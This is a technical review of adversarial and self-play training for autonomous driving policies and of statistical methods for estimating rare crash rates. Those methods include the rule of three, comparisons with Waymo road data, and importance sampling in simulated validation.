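AlignADV also chooses which scenes to practise. A second network predicts the current driver's chance of success, p, in each scene. Its inputs include the driver's actions in 149 standard situations, which the researchers call a *behavioural fingerprint*. They also include the driver's actions and value estimates in stored moments from the same scene. The algorithm draws each scene with a probability proportional to 1 − p, so a scene with a 20% chance of success comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance.

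This rule favours the hardest scenes over those of medium difficulty, so it relies on the solvability check to exclude unsolvable ones. The network's predictions were right about 73% of the time. In the 10% of cases where the network was most confident that the driver would fail, the driver failed 88.5% of the time.

The table shows results on 98 test scenes from the Waymo dataset, in their recorded form and with an adversarial vehicle.

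| Training | Crashes, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.69% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.73% |
| Solvable scenes, random choice | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.84% |
| AlignADV | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.30% |

AlignADV had 26% fewer crashes in normal traffic than CAT, or about four fewer in the 98 scenes. The solvability check lowered the crash rate by only 1.16 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. A small effect is expected because only 4% of the original scenes were unsolvable, although CAT may have chosen them more often because it selects for likely collisions. Choosing scenes by predicted success lowered the crash rate by another 3 points.

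The complete method needed 564,274 simulation steps to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%, which is 40.6% fewer than CAT. That count appears to leave out the preparation, which included running the expert through thousands of scenes, recording drivers at many stages of training, and training two more drivers to supply value estimates.

### Handing control to an expert

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, combine adversarial traffic with an explicit measure of risk. Their method, SAGE, trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. It combines the predictions into a signal that the paper calls fear:

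F = βc + (1 − β)σ

Here c is the predicted chance of a violation, σ is the models' uncertainty, and β sets the weight of each. If F exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, and the driver later learns from the expert's actions. The threshold falls when the models' recent predictions have been poor. For example, with β = 0.5, a 10% chance of a violation and an uncertainty of 0.5 give F = 0.3. The driver would keep control in familiar traffic, where the threshold might be 0.4, but the expert would take over in unfamiliar traffic, where poor predictions might have lowered it to 0.2.

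Hu and colleagues describe σ as epistemic uncertainty, but their formula averages the spread that each model predicts for its own outcome, which mainly measures randomness. σ could be small even if the models disagreed completely about the next state, as long as each predicted a small spread. RARARL's variance has the opposite limitation, because it captures disagreement between models but not randomness. SAGE can still respond to a known danger because c doesn't disappear as data accumulate.

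SAGE also subtracts a multiple of F from the values it learns, so the caution remains after training, when the expert is no longer available. The multiplier rises when average fear is above a target and falls when it is below. It therefore doesn't have to be fixed by hand, as λ is in RARARL.

Hu and colleagues also use a formula to set the crash penalty, making it high enough that a trip certain to end in a crash is always worth less than any safe trip. Without the fear terms, a penalty above about 10.6 is enough when rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and the crash comes after ten steps. RARARL's reward does not meet this condition, as the comparison with a parked car showed. The formula covers only crashes that are certain to happen, so a driver may still accept a small risk of crashing for a faster trip.

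The researchers trained drivers on Waymo scenes with vehicles redirected towards risky encounters, and tested the drivers on 100 other scenes. FNI-RL, an earlier method, also learns a fear signal.

| Driver | Collisions, normal | Collisions, adversarial | Speed, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 9.26 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 8.87 m/s |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 8.79 m/s |

SAGE cut collisions in adversarial traffic by 70% compared with SAC and was only 5% slower in normal traffic. But unlike SAC, it had help from an expert that had already trained to convergence, and the results don't include the expert's own collision rate. The comparison also doesn't show how much the adversarial traffic contributed to the improvement.

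Hu and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot indoors, at under half a metre per second. It reached its goal in all 80 trials, which covered four layouts, two of them with moving obstacles. With only 80 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%.

### What replaced the risk measure

Among these adversarial methods, only SAGE keeps an explicit measure of risk in the driver's objective.

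| Method | What the adversary controls | What it aims for | Driver's measure of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARARL | The car's own actions | Lower return and high disagreement | Ensemble variance |
| CARRL | Sensor readings | Collisions | None |
| ADV-0 | Another vehicle's path | Lower return | None |
| AlignADV | Another vehicle's path | Avoidable collisions | None |
| SAGE | Other vehicles' paths | Risky encounters | Predicted violations and uncertainty |

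CARRL, ADV-0 and AlignADV train driving policies to maximise expected return, as RARL did, so any extra caution comes mainly from the traffic or disturbances in training. RUDC instead uses a risk measure and no adversary.

An adversary's goal can amount to a risk measure, however. ADV-0's ideal adversary minimises the driver's expected return plus a penalty of τ times D, the distance from normal traffic. The lowest total it can reach is

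−τ log E[exp(−J/τ)]

where the average E is taken over normal traffic. This quantity is known as the *entropic risk measure*. A driver trained against the ideal adversary is therefore risk-averse about normal traffic, and τ sets how much.

Suppose a trip returns 10, or −50 if it ends in a crash, and the chance of a crash is 1%. The average return is 9.4. At τ = 20, the ideal adversary raises the chance of a crash to 17%, and the risk measure is 6.5. At τ = 10, it raises the chance to 80%, and the measure is −6.1.

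Unlike RARARL's variance, these figures don't shrink as the driver gathers data. The equivalence resembles the result for CVaR, except that CVaR's adversary has a fixed budget instead of a penalty. It holds only for an ideal adversary, and ADV-0's trained adversary may fail to find the path that causes the crash.

### The price in ordinary traffic

Adversarial training improved normal driving in some of these studies and harmed it in others. ADV-0 cut crashes in recorded traffic from 20.9% to 15.9%. At CARRL's left turn, neither CARRL nor PPO crashed when undisturbed, but CARRL drove more slowly. The results may differ because PPO already avoided crashes in normal driving, while drivers trained only on recorded traffic still crashed in about a fifth of normal scenes. Practice with aggressive vehicles may therefore have taught those drivers skills they also needed in normal traffic.

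The share of adversarial scenes in training also matters. *RiskStage* (2026) retrained three camera-based driving systems on mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% adversarial scenes. In *open-loop* tests, a system plans a path through a recorded scene but the car never follows it. All three systems had the fewest collisions in adversarial open-loop tests after training only on adversarial scenes, with reductions of 9% to 12%. In *closed-loop* tests, where the car follows the plan and its actions affect what happens next, they scored best when a quarter or half of the training scenes were adversarial.

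*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found a similar conflict between the two kinds of test. Its method generates dangerous scenes that target the weaknesses of one driving system. Training on these scenes cut the closed-loop collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for one system, SparseDrive, and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another, DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive's collision rate in normal recorded scenes did not change.

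Dangerous scenes that were not aimed at either system helped less. They reduced SparseDrive's collision rate to 19.1% but raised DiffusionDrive's slightly, to 38.8%. Yet the same scenes gave DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate in the adversarial open-loop test. A driving system can therefore improve on recordings of dangerous traffic without crashing less when it drives.

### Self-play without an adversary

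The main alternative to these methods is *self-play*, which has no dedicated adversary. A single policy controls all the road users in a simulation, and each one pursues its own goal. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy at Apple with the simulator Gigaflow, which puts up to 150 road users in a scene.

Dangerous situations arise because each road user's reward has its own random weights for factors such as collisions, red lights and comfort. Some road users therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. The policy receives the weights of the road user it controls but not those of the others, so it has to cope with drivers it can't predict.

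*TerraZero* (2026) adds that self-play adjusts its own difficulty. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and interactions become harder without a designer scripting them. But more skilful traffic isn't necessarily more dangerous, so self-play does not ensure that rare crashes become common enough to learn from.

Gigaflow compensates with scale, covering 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in a full training run that takes under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, a run costs less than $8,000. Most of this driving is uneventful, so the algorithm compares each action's outcome with the value estimate's prediction and discards the steps where the two differ least, up to 80% of the total. This concentrates learning on unusual moments, much as an adversary is meant to.

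The trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. It beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them. In 44,097 scenes from the Waymo dataset, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault, about one in 8,800 scenes. Most of the others happened because a simulated car drove into the policy's car or because the scene began with a collision.

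ADV-0's and AlignADV's drivers crashed in 12% to 16% of normal scenes from the same dataset, but this doesn't show that self-play is better than training against an adversary. Gigaflow's policy trained on about a trillion steps, a million times as many as AlignADV's driver, and the simulators and traffic rules differ. The figure of 3 million kilometres also comes from driving among copies of the policy, as in training. RARARL's test has a similar weakness because it used a familiar adversary.

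An independent attempt to reproduce the approach had mixed results. Sisask and colleagues trained a policy with about a tenth as many network weights as Gigaflow's on 57 years of driving. On one set of CARLA routes, it had a driving score of 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Most of the gap came from traffic lights, stop signs and navigation, while collisions with other vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar. The policy tended to stop at stop signs when another vehicle was approaching, although it had no reward for stopping. However, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation in 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers reviewed.

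Other studies question how much of the success comes from self-play. *CaRL* (2025) trained a driver without self-play on a billion steps, a thousandth of Gigaflow's experience, and scored 93.1 on the nuPlan benchmark against Gigaflow's 93.8. The paper still regards self-play as a promising addition because it can prepare a driver for varied traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) tested self-play more directly by training one driver among recorded and rule-based vehicles, and others among up to ten copies of themselves. Self-play brought no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates.

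The variety of training scenes may matter more. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by self-play on ten maps collided in 46.6% of tests among rule-based vehicles. The rate fell to 10.1% with 1,000 maps and 7.6% with 50,000. Human examples helped when maps were scarce. With 100 maps, half an hour of human driving cut the rate from 34.6% to 22.4%.

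Self-play also takes a lot of compute for driving policies that receive only camera images, as RARARL's did. Rowe and colleagues first trained a policy that receives exact positions, then trained a camera-based policy to imitate it while driving among copies of itself. This method reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning directly from images.

### Failures that more practice repeats

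In self-play, additional driving improves a policy less and less. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu et al., 2026) reports that a policy masters common situations early and then repeats the same mistakes in difficult ones. Most of the remaining failures in a well-trained policy are trips that run out of time rather than crashes, for example because the car keeps waiting for a gap.

Their remedy is to search for a solution to each failure instead of creating new dangers. The algorithm rewinds a failed trip to the last recorded moment when the value estimate was still fairly high. The same policy tries again from that point in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other vehicles react. A successful attempt counts only if it causes no new crashes or road departures among the other vehicles, makes none happen earlier, and succeeds again with fresh random choices. The policy then learns to drive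 that way in its normal style.

This extra training used a billion steps, 1% of the original self-play budget. It raised the policy's scores in all eight kinds of test traffic and resolved many of the trips that had run out of time. Simply making the policy more aggressive did not achieve the same balance between safety and completed trips.

Training can also target rare events directly. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) takes a first step by retraining self-play policies for behaviour that seldom appears in the recorded data. Another option is to add adversaries to self-play, but in the closest test so far, Marvi and colleagues' probing agents left the collision rate almost unchanged.

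## How to measure a rare crash rate

Tang and colleagues recorded no collisions in 100 left turns, but a collision rate of about 3% could still produce that result. A test without crashes rules out only high crash rates, and the rates that matter on public roads are far lower.

### What a test without crashes proves

Suppose a driver crashes with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent. The chance of no crash in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

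(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, a driver's true crash rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 episodes without a crash. That limit falls to 0.6% after 500 crash-free episodes and 0.3% after 1,000. To show that a driver crashes less than once in 100,000 episodes, a tester would need 300,000 episodes without a crash.

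The rule assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble the conditions the driver will meet later. A thousand laps of one oval from the same starting position provide much less information than a thousand different trips.

The tester must also choose one saved version of the driver before the test, rather than test several and pick the best, as may have happened in the racing experiment. If 20 versions each crash in 3% of episodes, the chance that at least one completes 100 episodes without a crash is about 62%.

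### Crashes per trip and crashes per mile

Simulation studies usually count crashes per episode, while road statistics count them per mile. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, based on 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. Its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.91.

Human drivers have about one injury crash per 51,000 five-mile trips, and Waymo has one per 280,000. Showing that a new driver is at least as safe as humans would take about 153,000 such trips without an injury crash. Showing that it matches Waymo's rate would take about 845,000.

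If each of 100 test episodes covers a tenth of a mile, the 3% bound corresponds to 300,000 crashes per million miles, more than 75,000 times the human injury-crash rate. This comparison is rough, because a left turn is riskier than a tenth of a mile of ordinary road and the 3% covers every collision, not only those with injuries.

Definitions also affect the comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo has to report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, while the human figures come from police reports. US road safety officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.7, still almost four times Waymo's rate. The human benchmark also differs by city, at 2.03 in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco.

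The comparison builds on peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

More serious crashes are harder to measure because there are fewer of them. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 50. The difference is clear, but with only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three times the measured rate.

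Human drivers travel about 100 million miles per fatal crash, according to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it does at least as well. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026), so even a record without a death would not yet have been enough.

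### Learning from weaker versions of the driver

Even in simulation, random testing wastes most of its miles because a good driver rarely crashes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018), from DeepMind, introduced a more efficient method. It was tested in TORCS, the simulator used for RARARL, but with a new, randomly generated track in each episode. Twelve numbers described each track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure.

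The difficulty is that a program can't learn to predict failures without examples of them. The researchers found examples in the driver's own training history, because earlier versions of the driver had crashed more often. The method has three steps:

1. Take the records of the last 150,000 training episodes, which include the track, the stage of training and whether the driver crashed.
2. Train a small neural network on these records to predict the probability of a crash on any given track.
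3. Generate 1,000 random tracks, run the finished driver only on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeat with new tracks until it crashes.

Across five separately trained drivers, this search took a median of 5 episodes to find a failure, compared with 1,000 for random testing. It reduced the time from 2.7 hours to about a minute, plus five minutes to train the predictor. Generating 10,000 tracks for each choice instead of 1,000 lowered the median to 3 episodes.

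The improvement was even larger for a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The guided search needed 33 episodes to find a fall. By the rule of three, random testing would need 330,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one, more than the humanoid's entire training used.

In another test, the researchers compared 50 saved versions of a humanoid. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't identify the safest. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the typical choice from random testing. Reliability didn't improve steadily during training, so taking the latest version would have been a poor strategy.

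The method assumes that early versions of a driver fail in ways related to the finished driver's failures. If early versions crash on sharp bends and the finished driver still does so occasionally, the predictor will choose the right tracks. Its probabilities may be far too high, but the search only needs it to rank the tracks correctly. If the finished driver has instead mastered sharp bends and developed a new fault on long straights, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong tracks.

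Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Repeating the situations in which a driver failed during training is even less reliable. This method found no failures in one humanoid, because the humanoid had learned to handle those particular situations.

### Correcting for a biased choice of tests

Finding one crash in five hand-picked episodes doesn't mean that the driver crashes 20% of the time. To estimate the crash rate, a tester can favour dangerous situations and then correct for having done so, a technique called *importance sampling*. Each crash counts with a weight

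w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is how likely situation x is naturally and q(x) is how likely it is in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all crashes divided by the number of episodes.

Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend and the driver crashes on 10% of those, but never on other tracks. The true crash rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 random episodes, the tester expects one crash and may easily see none.

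Now suppose the tester uses hairpin tracks in half of the episodes. About 50 of the 1,000 episodes end in a crash, a raw rate of 5%. Hairpin tracks are 50 times as common in the test as in nature, so each crash gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%, which matches the true rate. Its typical error is about 14% of the true rate, compared with about 100% for random testing.

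The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals the true rate. A single test can still mislead if the tester overlooked a danger. Suppose the driver also crashes in one of every 1,000 episodes on ordinary tracks, which makes the true rate about 0.2%. The test includes only 500 ordinary tracks, so there is a 61% chance that the driver crashes on none of them and the estimate stays near 0.1%, half the true rate. Each crash on an ordinary track has a weight of 1.98, so it adds almost 0.2 percentage points to the estimate.

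Uesato and colleagues choose each track with a probability proportional to the square root of its predicted crash probability. A track with a predicted probability of 4% is twice as likely to be chosen as one with 1%, and a crash on it counts half as much. With a perfect predictor, this rule gives the most precise estimate possible when chance also affects the outcome on each track. The estimate is less precise if the predictor is imperfect, but it remains unbiased as long as the predictor never gives a crash probability of zero to a track where a crash is possible.

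In TORCS, the weighted method needed 750 episodes to estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. Because a poor predictor often makes the estimate too low, the researchers suggest running both methods side by side and using the random result if it includes several failures. In the worst case, this doubles the amount of testing.

### Three numbers for one driver

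Papers on adversarial driving often switch between three measures: the crash rate under attack, the crash rate in natural traffic, and the number of failures found. A driver can improve on one and get worse on another.

In the following example, an adversary tests a driver before and after additional training. The adversary mostly uses sudden cut-ins, which are very rare in natural traffic.

| Situation | Share of natural trips | Share of attacks | Crashes before | Crashes after |
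|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cut-in | 0.001% | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Stopped car beyond a bend | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 3% |

The crash rate under attack falls from 45.1% to 4.8%. But the driver has become slightly worse at avoiding stopped cars, which are a hundred times as common as cut-ins in natural traffic. Its natural crash rate therefore doubles, from 15 to about 30 crashes per million trips. It can still fail in two situations.

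A lower crash rate under attack guarantees a lower natural rate only if the driver gets no worse in any situation. Otherwise, the tester needs to know how common each situation is. Converting CARRL's collision rates to a natural rate, for instance, would require an estimate of how often real sensor readings are wrong in the same way.

The number of failures found depends on how long the tester searches and how they group similar cases, so it isn't a crash rate either. A longer search finds more failures even if the driver stays the same.

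*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports all three kinds of result for the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe. In a set of deliberately risky cases where a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, the system collided in 79% of runs. In simulated natural traffic, its estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. It also failed 8 of 14 basic driving skills, where a single collision was enough to fail.

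Individual failures are still useful for repairs. In one case, when another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed list of test cases could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it.

### Traffic that attacks at critical moments

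Importance sampling is much harder for the behavior of other vehicles than for track shapes. A track shape is fixed for an episode, but other vehicles keep making decisions throughout it, and the episode's weight is the product of the weights of all those decisions.

Suppose a vehicle naturally chooses a dangerous manoeuvre half the time, and a tester raises this to 90%. The average squared weight, which determines how noisy the estimate can be, is 2.8 after one decision and about 750 million after 20. Many earlier methods therefore worked only for short scenes with few vehicles.

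Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simplified the problem by changing as few decisions as possible. All vehicles in their simulation normally behave as they do in recorded traffic. A neural network controls when, and with what probability, one of them makes a dangerous move. Its reward depends on the precision of the final crash rate estimate, not on the number of crashes it causes.

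The rarity of crashes also makes this network hard to train, because most moments of driving contain no danger. The researchers discarded those moments and joined the rest. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. Training on the remaining steps succeeded, while ordinary reinforcement learning on all the steps made no progress.

The 2024 version of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* proves that if only one example in a million contains useful information, learning from all examples makes the variance of the training signal at least a million times higher than learning from the useful ones alone. The proof uses a simplifying assumption that is most realistic early in training.

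Feng and colleagues first tested a simulated driver on 400-metre stretches of two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.321% of episodes in the adversarial traffic and 0.0000158% in natural traffic, a roughly 20,000-fold difference. The natural rate equals 0.64 crashes per million miles. After weighting, the results from the adversarial traffic agreed with the natural crash rate and the natural mix of crash types and severities.

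To estimate the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, a tester needs to see about 30 natural crashes, which took 190 million episodes. The adversarial traffic gave the same precision after about 91,000 episodes, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The same trained traffic was about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic at testing a different driver. For 25-kilometre trips, it reduced the number of trips needed by a factor of 940, from 1.7 million to 1,800.

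A higher crash rate under attack does not necessarily mean a more accurate estimate of the natural crash rate. In one failed variant, the researchers trained the network on traffic that it already controlled. The crash rate under attack rose substantially during training, but the resulting test underestimated the natural crash rate.

Other methods also use episodes that don't end in a crash. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) records the shortest time to a collision in each episode and estimates how often that time falls below a safety threshold. This distinguishes a near miss from an empty road, which a record of crashes alone can't do. However, a driver that often comes close to other vehicles isn't necessarily the one that hits them most often.

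Testers can also choose more demanding roads for real test drives. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews this approach and notes that its benefit is hard to quantify, a gap that importance sampling could fill. CrashSim, a system described in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), selects records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the behaviour of simulated vehicles. This may make the generated crashes more realistic, but estimating a crash rate still requires knowing how often such scenes occur.

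### From simulated crashes to real ones

Importance weights correct for the adversary's choices but don't correct errors in the simulator. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as simulated ones, the simulated rate of the resulting crashes will be about half the true rate, however many episodes the tester runs. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased in the sense that it matches the rate in their simulated natural traffic.

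*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), a companion paper by Liu and colleagues, explains how they tried to bring simulated traffic closer to real crash statistics. Each simulated human driver occasionally fails to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a short time. The researchers run the simulation, compare its mix of crash types with real data, and adjust how often each kind of error occurs, repeating this until the mix is close to the real one.

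The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. This is only a limited test of the simulator, because the researchers had already adjusted the traffic to fit crash statistics. The comparison also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an autonomous car.

Autoware's estimated crash rate, about 1,000 times the human rate, comes from this traffic. It is based on around 3,500 laps of a simulated test site, which took 936 hours. The software received the exact positions of all other road users instead of detecting them with cameras and other sensors. The estimate therefore excludes crashes caused by detection errors, which a real car would also have.

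The earlier study by Feng and colleagues tested a real car running Autoware at the same site, Mcity in Michigan. The car drove on an empty track while its software reacted to virtual traffic. The study's figures imply a natural crash rate of about 1.4 per million tests, whereas the 2026 estimate is about 3,000 per million miles. The difference in units can't explain this gap, because the two rates would match only if each test were less than a metre long. The cause is unclear, since the software, the route and the traffic model may all have changed between the studies. Estimates that can differ by a factor of about 2,000 between two studies at one site are a weak basis for predicting crashes on public roads.

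Tests with real cars avoid some of these problems but are usually small. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla at Mcity with a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms. It passed all ten cases, but under the exact version of the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% in such cases.

The most informative test would compare one driver's simulated crash rate with its rate on public roads. None of these studies does so. The Autoware estimates come from virtual traffic, and Waymo's published rates come from the road. For a driver with 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, measuring the real rate to within 30% would take about 42 million miles, so only the operator of a large fleet could make the comparison.
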